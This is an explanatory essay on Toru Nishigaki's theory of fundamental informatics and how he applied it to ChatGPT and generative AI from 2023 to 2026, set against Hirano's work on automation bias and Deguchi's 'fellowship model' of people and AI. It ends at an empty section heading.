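# Toru Nishigaki on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

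## Nishigaki's theory of information before ChatGPT

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通, born 1948) is a Japanese computer engineer turned information theorist and professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. Since the early 2000s, he has argued that meaning belongs to living things and that computers only process signs. He has continued the argument in three books since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: The Super-Digital World (January 2023), The Trap of Digital Society (November 2023) and AI Anthropology (May 2026).

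According to the author note in the first of these, *超デジタル世界* (2023), Nishigaki studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo, took a doctorate in engineering, worked as a senior researcher at the electronics company Hitachi, and then held chairs at Meiji University, the University of Tokyo and Tokyo Keizai University. Nishigaki's interest in artificial intelligence goes back to the 1980s, according to Hitachi's online interview series *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ*. In the lecture slides *情報と心* (2012), "Information and Mind", Nishigaki describes this career as a move from computer engineering to informatics, and from the sciences to the humanities.

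### Information as what matters to a living thing

The theory grew out of a classroom problem. In *基礎情報学の射程* ("The Range of Fundamental Informatics", a journal paper of about 2012), Nishigaki recalls asking graduate students of informatics what information is and how to measure it, and getting muddled answers. One puzzle is that a reader can finish a thick book and complain that it held little information, although by the engineer's measure it holds a lot. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in the 1940s, measured information by improbability, so a sign that occurs with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, regardless of what it means or to whom. Nishigaki accepts this measure for analysing how efficiently a channel carries signs, but traces the trouble to people applying the same model to conversation, as if a speaker's meaning travelled to the listener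 like a parcel.

Fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), which Nishigaki's laboratory began to build in the early 2000s, defines information as whatever has significance for a living thing. Significance here means value for going on living, and dictionary meaning is only part of it. In a 2004 definition, information is "a pattern by which a living thing generates patterns". The physical pattern is only the carrier, and the information itself is the pattern's effect on what the living thing does.

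Nishigaki distinguishes life information, social information and machine information. When someone touches a hot pan, nerves fire, the hand jerks back, and the person becomes wary of that pan. This change in the person is life information, which a cat could also have. If the person then says "itai", Japanese for "it hurts", that is social information, which is life information that people have expressed in shared signs, with sign and meaning still joined for anyone who knows the language. If the person types the word into a phone to tell a friend, the phone stores and sends its first character, 痛, as the Unicode number 75DB. That is machine information, signs that a system stores, sends or processes without regard to their meaning. Machine information doesn't require a computer, and Nishigaki also includes the letters that ancient scribes copied.

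Nishigaki's three kinds of information are nested, so all machine information is also social information, and all social information is also life information. He calls it a beginner's mistake to treat them as separate categories, with DNA in the first, newspapers in the second and digital data in the third. The pain is still latent in the number 75DB, and when the friend reads the message and winces, new life information arises. Nishigaki therefore rejects the idea that material on the internet has no living meaning for people because it is "only" machine information. The kinds also influence each other in both directions. People think by going back and forth between images and words, and a phrase that someone has just formed can change how the next thing strikes them.

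In the 2012 paper, Nishigaki argued that for most of history machine information had reached people by way of social information: a poet wrote, a press copied, and the reader interpreted the poet. Computers make a second route possible. Programs rearrange and multiply signs by rules that have no direct connection with anyone's interpretation, and the results then prompt new meaning in the people who encounter them. Nishigaki gave artificial intelligence as an example and thought this direct contact between machine and life information was probably the area that most needed study. His account also fits the experience of reading a chatbot's answer well, though he wrote it ten years before such answers were common.

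### Why nothing has meaning for a machine

To get from this definition to a claim about computers, Nishigaki relies on an idea borrowed from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Maturana had shone light into pigeons' eyes and found no clear correlation between the light's wavelength and the pattern of excitation in the retina. The pigeon's nervous system seemed to respond on the basis of its own past, unlike a device that turns a given input into a given output. This led to the concept of an autopoietic ("self-producing") system, one that produces its own components and sets its own rules of operation, as a living cell does. A machine, by contrast, is an allopoietic system, made by something else to produce something other than itself.

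Strictly speaking, a mind that works only on its own past cannot receive anyone else's meaning, and the original theory of autopoiesis had no place for the transmission of information. Nishigaki keeps the closed minds but arranges systems in layers, which allows something like transmission. In a company meeting, each employee thinks privately. If A makes a remark and B takes it up, a communication has occurred in the company, which is a higher-level system, and Nishigaki counts this as quasi-transmission between A and B. If everyone ignores the remark, transmission has failed. With these layers, freedom also depends on the viewpoint. Employees who must keep to the agenda look almost like machines following outside rules from the company's viewpoint, but from their own they are thinking for themselves.

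Meaning, on this account, appears after the fact. A living thing tries something, the act turns out to be of some use, and the choice becomes part of the stock of meanings that guides the next act. Nishigaki does not set the case against machine meaning out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Meaning arises only for an autopoietic system, because it comes from that system's own record of living.
2. A computer is allopoietic: people build it and supply its rules.
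3. So nothing has meaning for a computer. It processes signs, and the meaning is there for the people who write and read them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It depends mostly on the first premise, which is close to a definition. Anyone who accepts that information is what matters to a living thing will find little left to dispute, but other readers will want to know why "meaning" should be tied to life at all. The later dispute over language models was mostly about that question.

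Nishigaki addresses an obvious difficulty with the second premise, which is that some programs learn. They change their own rules as data come in, and even their designers may be unable to predict the next output. The answer can be put in symbols. Let *f*ₜ be the rule that turns an input into an output at time *t*. In an ordinary program *f* stays the same. In a learning program it changes, say by *f*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*f*ₜ, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the latest input, but engineers have fixed both the starting rule *f*₀ and the rule of change *g*. Anyone who has *f*₀, *g* and the full record of inputs can recompute every output, given enough time. Following the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, Nishigaki holds that nobody can do this for a living thing, because its present rule depends on its past rules as well as its past inputs, and an observer can't know the form of this dependence. For example, a pet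 may not eat its favourite food today, even though its owner expects it to.

The learning program and the animal both depend on past rules, but they differ in whether *g* can be known. It is knowable for the program and, Nishigaki says, unknowable for the animal. He means unknowable in principle, not just that nobody has written it down yet, because no one can observe another creature's meanings from outside. A determinist about the brain would not accept that.

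Nishigaki's collaborators drew the same line between people and machines. Shigeo Kawashima, his co-author on a 2019 book about the ethics of AI, compares the two in a table in the chapter *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* ("Between the Sameness and Difference of Humans and Machines"). Kawashima marks logical inference, self-regulation, self-copying, learning and the workings of neurons as common to both. For example, a spam filter learns and an air conditioner regulates itself. He gives each a half-mark for autonomy because the word means different things in the two cases, and marks only autopoiesis as exclusive to humans. Nishigaki and Takenouchi (2009) add the qualification in *The Informatic Turn* that a machine cannot be an observer by itself, but can form part of one when people and machines work together as a complex system.

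### The singularity, will and responsibility

In AI Genron (AI原論, 2018), Nishigaki used the theory to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the prediction that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and then improve itself beyond human control. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolates from the growth of computing speed. Yamamoto's chapter-by-chapter review, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* (2019), summarises Nishigaki's argument. Believers in the singularity want to reverse-engineer the human brain to build a machine that attains absolute knowledge, beyond anything people can know. Nishigaki replies that the brain is an imperfect organ that serves survival, so copying it does not guarantee anything higher. He also argues that linking many specialised AI systems through the cloud does not help, because human beings still write the description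 of how the network operates.

This is a stronger objection to the idea that machines could have absolute knowledge than to the idea that they could have superhuman skill. It gives no reason to think a machine couldn't outdo every person at a long list of tasks without coming near the kind of truth Nishigaki has in mind.

The theory leads more directly to Nishigaki's view that machines have no will. AI Ethics (AI倫理, 2019), which Nishigaki wrote with Kawashima, gives the reasoning in a passage quoted in Sakurai's *AIと倫理* (2020). Others may be able to guess what a being with free will is going to do, but they cannot predict it completely. This unpredictability is the condition for autonomy in the theory's sense, and only an autonomous being can be a moral subject who answers for its acts. A program whose outputs someone could in principle recompute does not meet the condition, so an AI system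 that does harm cannot itself be blamed.

Nishigaki worried that people would blame AI anyway. According to Yamamoto's account of AI Genron, people who deal with a networked system often can't tell whether a person or a program is answering them, and in a complicated decision the human and computed parts become too entangled to separate. An investor can then say that the AI gave bad advice, or an operator that the AI made the decision. Nishigaki feared that a few people would use such systems to control others while no one took responsibility for the damage, and that automatic scoring of people could become a cover for racial discrimination. In the book's harshest image, the public takes AI output for a divine oracle. Nishigaki proposed building "intelligence amplifiers" instead, tools that strengthen human judgment without replacing it.

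AI Ethics also has a constructive side. In the passages that Sakurai quotes, moral views come from the experience of people who each live in a world of their own and can imagine someone else's. Societies form their norms by pooling those views. An AI system has no such experience, so it can't contribute a moral view, though designers can make it follow norms that people have agreed on. The book concedes that even this gets difficult once a system learns, because the system then becomes unpredictable in a way that would count towards free will in a person, and its designers can no longer easily check that it is following the norms.

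In *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体*, a chapter on society and technology as a single working system, Kawashima extended the point from individuals to whole societies. The danger it describes is a "distorted autonomy" in which society, with AI in between, still runs by its own rules but in a way that shuts some people out.

### How a large language model works

Nishigaki returned to the theory in New Fundamental Informatics (新基礎情報学, NTT Publishing, 2021). Fujioka's *What is information in the first place?* lists it after the earlier volumes of 2004 and 2008. The 2021 book was the last to set out the theory before ChatGPT, and the technique behind ChatGPT already existed by then.

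A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program represents each token as a long list of numbers and combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic, so that the result at each position depends on what came before it. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next. At the start of training, these probabilities are close to random. The training procedure computes an error of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, and in newer models also on problems whose solutions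 a computer can check. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the conversation and computes new probabilities, repeating these steps until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

Such a program easily fits Nishigaki's second premise. The tokens are machine information, derived from social information that people wrote down, and the training procedure is a *g* that engineers chose. Randomness makes no difference in principle, since anyone who has recorded the random numbers can repeat the run.

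In AI Ethics, Nishigaki forecast that computers could manage little more than routine replies because they do not interpret the world through a body, and that machine translation could not handle a novel. The book attributed these limits to a lack of symbol grounding, the connection between a sign and what it stands for in the world. Sakurai, writing in January 2020, agreed that language technology did not handle meaning but was less sure how far this limited its performance. Programs such as word2vec were already turning words into lists of numbers, and Sakurai expected that deep learning on such lists might bring a machine's answers closer to a person's. Even if nothing has meaning for a machine, as Nishigaki argued from autopoiesis, it does not follow that the machine cannot translate a novel. That conclusion also requires the premise, which ChatGPT later put to the test, that nobody and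 nothing can handle language well without grasping what it means.

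## The two books of 2023: digitalisation, ChatGPT and judgment by algorithm

The Super-Digital World (超デジタル世界), Nishigaki's first book after the release of ChatGPT, seems to be mainly about where DX and the metaverse are heading, as its subtitle indicates. It came out in the paperback series Iwanami Shinsho in January 2023, about two months after the chatbot. DX, or digital transformation, is the Japanese policy and business term for reorganising institutions around digital technology. The metaverse is a network of shared virtual spaces that people enter as animated figures, an idea that had been in fashion since Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. The publisher's summary and the headings of the opening chapter do not mention ChatGPT or generative AI, and Nishigaki had little time to add a reference to them. The book is therefore better evidence of how he saw digital policy just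 before ChatGPT's release than of what he thought about chatbots.

### Digital defeat and open networks

The opening chapter has sections on Japan's "digital defeat", the setbacks of government digitalisation and the essence of DX. In Japanese public debate, "digital defeat" usually refers to the first year of the pandemic. In 2020 the government promised every resident 100,000 yen and invited online applications, but many town halls had to check them by hand against their own registers, and some told people to apply on paper instead. For months, the official contact-tracing app failed to alert many Android users. The government responded by creating a Digital Agency in September 2021.

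In its summary of the book, Iwanami asks whether heading straight for digitalisation is the right choice at all. This question goes beyond the usual lesson that Japan fell behind and must catch up.

Nishigaki's chapter title defines DX as the move to open networks. Japanese ministries, municipalities and companies had long ordered separate systems from separate suppliers, and a record made in one office mostly stayed there. Opening the networks lets other offices and programs use the same record. In fundamental informatics, a clerk's note becomes machine information once it enters the system, and the further it travels, the less likely its next reader is to know what the clerk meant. This is an application of Nishigaki's theory, not a summary of the chapter, but it suggests why someone with his views would hesitate over a reform that most commentators treated as a technical matter.

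### What generative AI does, and when to use it

*The Trap of Digital Society* (デジタル社会の罠), which Mainichi published in November 2023, has a subtitle about how generative AI will change Japan. The publisher's one-line summary mentions a discussion of the limits and possibilities of science, but gives no argument about chatbots. Nishigaki explained his views clearly in *リンゴが何にも言わなくても* ("Even If the Apple Says Nothing"), an interview about children and digital technology published in the Asahi Shimbun's GLOBE+ on 21 May 2026. The interview came two and a half years after the book, so it shows what he thought by then and not necessarily what he wrote in 2023.

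In the interview, Nishigaki describes generative AI as statistics applied to an enormous body of text. When word A appears, the program brings in B and then C to calculate "plausible" text. He contrasts this with a small child who says "I'm hungry" because of a bodily need. Nishigaki considers that bodily reality the basis of all language.

This is a fair short description of a language model, but a little too simple. A program based only on which words tend to follow which would soon produce text that was off topic, whereas a large language model's output can stay relevant to a question asked several pages earlier. Nishigaki's description also leaves out the later stages of training.

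The word "plausible" points to why such programs go wrong. Training a program to predict text rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. The likely continuation is usually true when many people have written accurately about a subject, but it may not be for an obscure author's minor works, where the program can produce a plausible title for a book that does not exist. Later training and access to search reduce such errors, but a wrong answer still reads as smoothly as a right one.

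Nishigaki advises users to apply AI to things they can judge for themselves and to keep the lead. He approves of asking it for a forgotten Chinese character or an English spelling, or having it check English prose, because the user can more or less tell whether the answer is sound. He is much more wary of generative AI in schools. He says that teaching children to use it uncritically while they are still acquiring language is the height of folly, and he sees little value in children learning to write good prompts quickly when the AI is only processing statistics.

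The rule works because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Most people who can't recall how to write a character will know it when they see it. But the rule excludes many of the uses people value most, such as translating a letter from a language they can't read. If applied to human experts, it would also exclude much of ordinary life, since few patients can judge a diagnosis. Patients trust doctors because doctors can be sued or lose their licences. If chatbots are different, it is less because users can't check the answers than because nobody is accountable for the answers in the same way. To make that point, Nishigaki has to rely on his older argument about responsibility.

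Even people who can judge ChatGPT's output do not always do so. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, though looking up cases is part of a lawyer's job.

### A change of wording

In the 2026 interview, Nishigaki repeats his earlier claim about meaning but argues for it differently. He talks about the body, imagination and experience, and doesn't mention autopoiesis or whether an observer could recompute a program's output. This may be partly because he was addressing newspaper readers rather than students of informatics. He also says he admires the technical power of generative AI, whereas AI Ethics had forecast that computers would manage little beyond routine replies.

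His example of imagination is "Ringo no Uta" ("The Apple Song"), a hit from just after the war, in which the singer understands an apple's feelings although the apple doesn't speak. By scientific logic apples have no feelings, yet people understand the line the first time they hear it. Nishigaki concludes that people have a capacity for metaphor and empathy, whereas a machine represents information in bits and calculates. A chatbot of 2026 could explain the lyric well, so the example is no longer much use as a test of performance. It can only support a claim about what produces that performance, which is harder to show.

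The other new element is abduction, the step from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. Nishigaki holds that human thought is a series of such steps, and that this is how people cope with entirely new situations, while AI relies only on past data. His example is ground that is wet in the morning. The obvious inference is that it rained in the night, but someone may have watered the ground to stop it drying out, or a pipe may have leaked.

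Suppose, using invented figures, that on past mornings when the ground was wet, the cause was rain 90% of the time, watering 8% and a leak 2%. Anyone who goes by the record alone will say "rain" every time and be right nine times in ten. Then a resident sees that the ground across the road is dry. The chance of that is 1% if it rained and 90% if it didn't. Multiplying each cause's original probability by the chance of the new observation gives 0.009 for rain, 0.072 for watering and 0.018 for a leak. Dividing each result by their total lowers the probability of rain from 90% to about 9% and makes watering the best explanation, at about 73%.

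A computer can do this arithmetic better than the resident can, but the resident thought of the pipe and looked across the road. Nishigaki attributes this to experience, which differs from person to person, so different people come up with different hypotheses.

This explains well why a record is not enough, but it explains less well how people differ from current AI. A chatbot asked about wet ground will offer all three explanations and may well suggest checking whether the road is dry. And if experience supports abduction, people rely on the past too. The remaining difference is that someone who is there can go on looking, while a program gets only what others have chosen to record. Even that depends on how people use the program, because some systems can now run their own searches and tests.

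### How people come to defer

That contrast matters most when an institution makes decisions about people. Suppose an employer's program for scoring job applications marks down a candidate for a two-year gap in employment. The gap is like the wet ground. In past records it may have coincided with poor results, but this candidate may have been caring for a parent. A recruiter who still treats the score as one piece of evidence, and not as the decision, could find out by asking.

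In *AIに不適合なアルゴリズム回避論*, Susumu Hirano, a legal scholar at Chuo University, uses automated hiring to explain why recruiters may not question an algorithm's score. Hirano discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's predictions, decisions and recommendations too much, and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a view one already holds. The two can reinforce each other, as when a recruiter sees a low score before opening an applicant's file and then reads the file for reasons to agree with it.

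Nishigaki's own statements, put together, make the problem worse over time. The argument, which draws on his books of 2018 and 2019 as well as the 2026 interview, runs roughly as follows:

1. A program gives plausible output whether or not the user is able to judge it.
2. Users who can't judge it, or don't trouble to, let it settle the matter.
3. Judgment depends on experience, so people who stop making such decisions gradually lose the means of telling when the output is wrong.
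4. When it is wrong, the program can't answer for the harm, and the people around it can each point to the program.

The third step is an inference from what Nishigaki says about experience and children. It needs evidence the most, because people who hand over routine decisions might use the time to get better at difficult ones. The fourth step is not inevitable, since a judge fined the New York lawyers even though ChatGPT had made up the cases. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when, as in hiring, a supplier wrote the program, a manager bought it and a recruiter merely followed it.

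Nishigaki also gives a cultural reason why people defer to machines. He says in the interview that computers come from the West and carry a monotheistic belief in an intelligence higher than the human, combined with a Greek belief that the world is made of logic. On that view, human thought is information processing, and a machine might surpass it. This may help explain the hopes of some people who build AI. It is a less convincing explanation of why a busy recruiter in Osaka would defer to an algorithm, since automation bias is enough to explain that. The view's origins also do not settle whether it is true.

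Hirano opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported American missiles on their way. Petrov did not defer to the system. He doubted the alarm and reported a malfunction, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and a real first strike would hardly begin with so few. This is abduction much as Nishigaki describes it, because Petrov found a better explanation of the signal than the one the system gave. But it is a single case, famous because he was right, and an officer with the same freedom to overrule the system could also dismiss a true alarm.

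Petrov knew the system well and had the authority to decide. Rules on human oversight are meant to give ordinary users similar knowledge and authority. Hirano takes examples of safeguards from Japanese government guidance on using AI, the draft of the European Union's AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The European draft called for overseers of high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias and able to override the output.

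### Are officials any better?

People may also trust algorithms too little, preferring a human decision even when the program's prediction is more accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Hirano reports the argument that this aversion imposes losses on society, then sets out objections to that argument. Human officials get tired, have favourites and disagree with one another, so a claimant's outcome may depend on which official handles the case.

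Suppose officials score claims whose correct scores later become known. Their average squared error is *b*² + *s*², where *b* is how far they lean in one direction on average and *s* is how widely they scatter around that average. If officials lean by 2 points and scatter by 6, the error is 4 + 36 = 40. A fixed scoring program always gives the same file the same score, so its *s* is zero. Even if it leaned by 6 points, three times as far as the officials, its error would be lower, at 36.

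The argument applies better to fixed scoring programs than to chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. The argument also averages over everyone. If the program's 6 points always count against one kind of claimant, no claimant of that kind will ever meet a lenient official, and applying again will bring the same result.

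Nishigaki does not address the point about consistency in the 2026 interview, but his remarks on democracy contain a partial answer. He says that nobody knows the future, so people with different experience have to compare their hypotheses, look for common ground and settle on the best solution for the time being. For him this is democracy, and education should prepare people for it. On this view, a society reasons by drawing on the variety that the arithmetic counts as error.

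That is a good answer where people confer, as a council does over a budget or a panel over a difficult appointment. It helps little when a claimant's file goes to one tired official, because variety among officials then just makes the result a matter of luck. A program that checked the official's scores for outliers would probably help, provided someone still had the time and authority to disagree with it.

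Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The argument concerns people whose roles already give them obligations to one another, such as judges, doctors and citizens. On this view, failing to offer a human decision in these cases degrades both the people it concerns and the people who handed it over. This goes further than Nishigaki's rule about using AI where one can judge the result, since a judge might be able to check a program's verdict and still owe the defendant a decision of her own. The argument is most persuasive when the program and the expert are equally good. If the program were clearly better, a patient might reasonably prefer its diagnosis to a doctor's, and the doctor's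 obligation might then be to explain that diagnosis and take responsibility for acting on it.

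## AI Anthropology, 2026: a position between acceptance and rejection

AI Anthropology: Super-Ethics for the Age of Generative AI (AI人類学) came out in May 2026, the same month as the GLOBE+ interview. The publisher's 2023 summary of The Super-Digital World did not mention ChatGPT. The summary in the National Diet Library's record of the new book opens with ChatGPT and the question of whether the explosive spread of conversational AI will bring humanity happiness. The book has 221 pages, and Part I is titled "Questions about Generative AI".

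### A computer like a brain

The first chapter, "The Arrival of the Brain-Type Computer", has sections on deep learning, large language models, the singularity hypothesis, and the third AI boom and its origin in big data. Japanese writers usually count three AI booms. In the first, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, researchers wrote programs that searched through possible moves or proofs. In the second, in the 1980s, they tried to write down experts' knowledge as rules, and the Japanese government spent ten years on the Fifth Generation Computer project, which built machines for logical inference. The rules were hard to write and harder to keep up to date. The third boom took off around 2012, when a deep learning program from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The program had learned from over a million labelled pictures instead of hand-written rules.

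Deep learning is "brain-type" in a limited sense. Its basic unit takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function *φ*:

*y* = *φ*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

If *φ* turns every negative total into zero, the unit outputs nothing until its inputs add up to enough, roughly as a nerve cell does. A deep network has many layers of such units, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b*. This resemblance is consistent with Nishigaki's theory, since his co-author Kawashima had already counted the workings of neurons among the things people and machines share. According to the theory, people and machines differ in how the whole system came about and what it lives for.

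The resemblance does make the singularity hypothesis more tempting. If thinking is what the brain's wiring does, and engineers can build similar wiring on a larger scale, then it seems a machine will eventually outthink people. In the GLOBE+ interview, Nishigaki disputes the first premise, that human thought is the same as information processing. He links that belief to monotheism and calls the computer a challenge to "a being beyond the human". He had already taken up this theme in AI Genron, the book Yamamoto reviewed, which is subtitled "The Rule of God and Human Freedom".

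The second chapter is called "The Causes of Japan's Digital Defeat", so Nishigaki has brought a subject from his 2023 book into a discussion of generative AI. One plausible link is that a town hall that never organized its records would struggle to check a chatbot's answers about them.

### The "third way"

The phrase "third way" comes from Kodansha's review page of 23 June 2026. In the summary, Kodansha says that generative AI has spread too far to turn back and that the book points to a third way that neither simply affirms nor denies AI. Kodansha published the book, so its recommendation is not independent evidence that the argument succeeds.

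"Between acceptance and rejection" is a fair description of Nishigaki's position, but the position isn't new. In AI Genron he argued against the singularity and still wanted engineers to build "intelligence amplifiers". Few people who write about AI accept or reject it without qualification, so the important difference between them is which uses they accept. Nishigaki accepts those where the user is able to judge the result.

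If there is no turning back, that line protects fewer people than it seems to. Someone who follows Nishigaki's advice can choose not to ask a chatbot about a contract she doesn't understand, but she can't stop a bank from using one to assess her loan. Institutions that use AI on other people therefore need a rule too.

The interview is about children, and Nishigaki's requests in it concern schools. He wants pupils to learn that a machine represents information as bits and calculates with them, and considers an education that neglects this unthinkable. He also sees no need for teaching that relies heavily on AI. For a ministry of education, this would mean explaining how the programs work before training anyone to use them. He makes no demands of AI companies in the interview, though the "intelligence amplifiers" of AI Genron were in effect a request to them.

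### "Anthropology" and "super-ethics"

The Japanese word for anthropology, 人類学, literally means the study of humankind. Kodansha asks in its summary whether generative AI is a stroke of luck for "us, humankind", and the library's summary ends by pairing AI with humanity. Judging by the title and these summaries, the book seems to be about the nature of the humans who live with AI, rather than fieldwork among chatbot users. Nishigaki also takes a somewhat anthropological approach in his remarks on monotheism and Greek logic, where he treats computing as the product of a particular culture and its beliefs.

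"Super-ethics" (超倫理) is harder to interpret because neither summary defines it. The prefix 超 can mean "very" or "beyond", so the subtitle could refer to a more demanding ethics or to one that goes beyond ethics as people usually understand it. Nishigaki had already put the same prefix before "digital" in the title of his January 2023 book.

Nishigaki might want more than the ethics of 2019 because AI Ethics dealt mainly with systems that decide or classify, where one can at least identify the decision and ask who made it. When a chatbot gives a worried user bad medical advice, no one at the company wrote the advice, the millions of people whose writing was used in training never intended it, and the user only asked a question. On Nishigaki's theory, the program can't have meant it either. Yet the advice has meaning for the user and may change what she does. Ethicists who look for the will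 behind an act will find very little here, so they have to assign duties in advance, for instance to whoever makes the program available to patients.

### What Nishigaki kept and what he changed

The table compares Nishigaki's positions before ChatGPT with what he told GLOBE+ in the month the book appeared.

| Question | Before ChatGPT | May 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Nothing has meaning for a computer, because people build it and supply its rules (*The Range of Fundamental Informatics*) | Machines only calculate with bits, and human language starts from the body (GLOBE+ interview) | Kept, reworded |
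| Machine autonomy | A program isn't autonomous, because someone could in principle predict it completely (AI Ethics, quoted by Sakurai) | AI relies only on past data, while people can form hypotheses about new situations (GLOBE+ interview) | Reworded |
| The singularity | Copying the brain won't produce absolute knowledge (AI Genron, summarised by Yamamoto) | It is doubtful that human thought is information processing at all (GLOBE+ interview) | Kept, reworded |
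| Responsibility | AI can't take the blame, and people may hide behind it (AI Ethics and AI Genron) | People should keep the initiative and use AI for what they can judge (GLOBE+ interview) | Reworded |
| Skill with language | Computers will manage little beyond routine replies (AI Ethics) | The technical power of generative AI deserves admiration (GLOBE+ interview) | Changed |

The new wording on autonomy matters most. The old argument was about what someone could know of a program in principle, so no improvement in the program could refute it. The claim that AI relies only on past data is partly about performance, so a program that copes well with a new kind of problem counts against it. Nishigaki has in effect given newspaper readers a version of his view that is easier to follow and easier to refute, though he hasn't withdrawn the older one.

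In 2018, writing about responsibility, Nishigaki worried about an investor who blames the AI for a loss. In 2026 he advises people on how to use AI without ending up in that position. The two views are consistent, because a person who could have judged the AI's advice has less excuse for blaming the program.

### Deguchi's fellowship model

Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, also looks for a position between two extremes, but his extremes are different. In its notice for his book on becoming "best friends" with AI, Kyoto University describes a debate split between AI dominating humans and AI becoming their slave. Deguchi sets out his alternative, the "fellowship model", in *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between People and AI"), lecture slides that Japan's communications ministry has put online.

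He accepts much of what Nishigaki disputes. For Deguchi, AI is already overtaking people in intellectual ability, and the danger is "human unemployment". By this he means more than lost jobs: people who have taken pride in being the most intelligent beings on earth may lose their self-respect and their sense of having a reason to exist. He blames a tradition going back to Aristotle that bases human worth on what people can do, and proposes to base it on something they can't do, which is to act alone. The argument has four steps:

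1. No one can carry out any bodily action alone. Riding a bicycle also takes the bicycle, its inventor and maker, roads, oxygen and gravity.
2. The subject of an action must be both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. The subject as a whole need not be aware of acting, so long as it includes someone who can be aware of taking part.
4. So the subject of every bodily action is not "I" but "WE", a system of many agents that includes the "I".

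Deguchi applies the same conclusion to thinking and deciding, because they also depend on the body. Without the "I" there would be no "WE", so each person is irreplaceable however clever machines become.

The bicycle example supports the first step well, that nobody acts without help, but it doesn't support the second, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Most people would say that gravity is a condition of cycling and that the cyclist does the cycling. Someone who keeps that distinction can accept the first step and still hold that "I" decide.

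Still, Deguchi has found a weakness in Nishigaki's current argument. In the interview, Nishigaki defends people's special place by citing abilities such as understanding a metaphor or forming a hypothesis, so each new ability in a machine makes that defence harder to maintain. Human worth as Deguchi describes it doesn't depend on who performs better, and neither did Nishigaki's original theory, which was based on what a living thing is.

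Nishigaki and Deguchi are closer on present-day AI than the talk of friendship suggests. Deguchi classes it as a "passive agent" without moral awareness, feelings or pain, and puts it in the outermost ring of the "WE", alongside other artefacts and stones. Its only right there is not to be thrown away without a special reason, a right he would extend to every possession. But he accepts that a future AI might become an active moral agent, and says it should then have the same position as humans. Nishigaki's theory rules this out as long as the AI is a machine that people build to produce something other than itself.

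The fellowship model forbids anyone to occupy the centre of the "WE" and make the others serve one side's interests. Neither humans nor AI may treat the other as slaves. AI also has a duty to stop users from using it to promote dictatorship or social inequality, and people must design and run it accordingly. An AI that breaks these rules loses its protection against disposal, so its owners may stop using it or scrap it. Deguchi calls this a punishment and notes that it doesn't require building a machine that can suffer.

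Nishigaki's old worry about responsibility applies here, because a company that publicly "punishes" its chatbot by switching it off has found a convenient culprit. Deguchi can reply that active agents carry the heavier duties, including the duty to use passive ones ethically, so scrapping the program doesn't absolve its owner. But this doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the supplier, the manager and the user, and calling the decision "ours" makes it harder to divide.

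### Who has the last word

Deguchi gives up the idea that a person decides alone but keeps a human right to the final say, at least over decisions that seriously affect that person's own body. Others may share in the final decision, but the "I" is the only one who must always take part. He sees nothing wrong with talking a matter over with an AI and settling it together, as with family or colleagues. But a joint decision violates the right if it is a sham because the AI has brainwashed the person, controls them or has made them dependent.

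The test is better at detecting manipulation than haste. A recruiter who approves forty scores in one morning is neither brainwashed nor addicted, and formally makes the final decision each time. Nishigaki's question of whether the user can judge the result comes closer to identifying the problem, though a recruiter who can judge the scores may still approve them without doing so.

Deguchi also wants to keep people involved because they and AI make different mistakes. In *AI時代に人間は不要か？* ("Are Humans Unnecessary in the Age of AI?"), an April 2026 talk, he calls AI a "probability machine". A single output is uncertain, but the relative frequency of each possible output is fixed beforehand. If a model gives the word "rain" a probability of 0.7 after a certain text, it will choose "rain" in about 700 of 1,000 runs. Deguchi holds that for a human brain, even the frequencies are settled only afterwards.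 This is close to Nishigaki's claim that no observer can know the rule a living thing follows. It is just as hard to test, because counting a person's choices gives their frequencies afterwards but can't show whether those frequencies were already settled.

Deguchi draws the case for cooperation from the science of measurement, so it doesn't need that claim. From the late nineteenth century, physicists measured the speed of light by both optical and electromagnetic methods and routinely got results that differed by more than chance could explain. They concluded that every method has its own bias, and they treated the biases as scattered around the true value. Comparing methods then exposes biases that repeating a single method would never reveal. Deguchi proposes that people and AI check each other in the same way.

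How well this works depends on how different the biases are. Suppose each of *n* judges has a typical bias of size *σ*, and let *ρ* measure how far their biases go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The typical error of their average is then

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With *σ* = 10, a person and an AI with unrelated biases reduce the error to about 7.1. If the correlation between their biases, *ρ*, is 0.8, the error is still 9.5. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably pick up many human biases. Deguchi's physicists had an advantage that chatbot users lack.

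The same formula applies to Nishigaki's hope that people with different experience will compare their hypotheses and find the best answer for the time being. A hundred people with unrelated biases would reduce the error to 1. If they all consult the same chatbot first and *ρ* rises to 0.5, the error is about 7.1, no better than that of two independent people.

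## Do language models only manipulate symbols? The claim and the evidence

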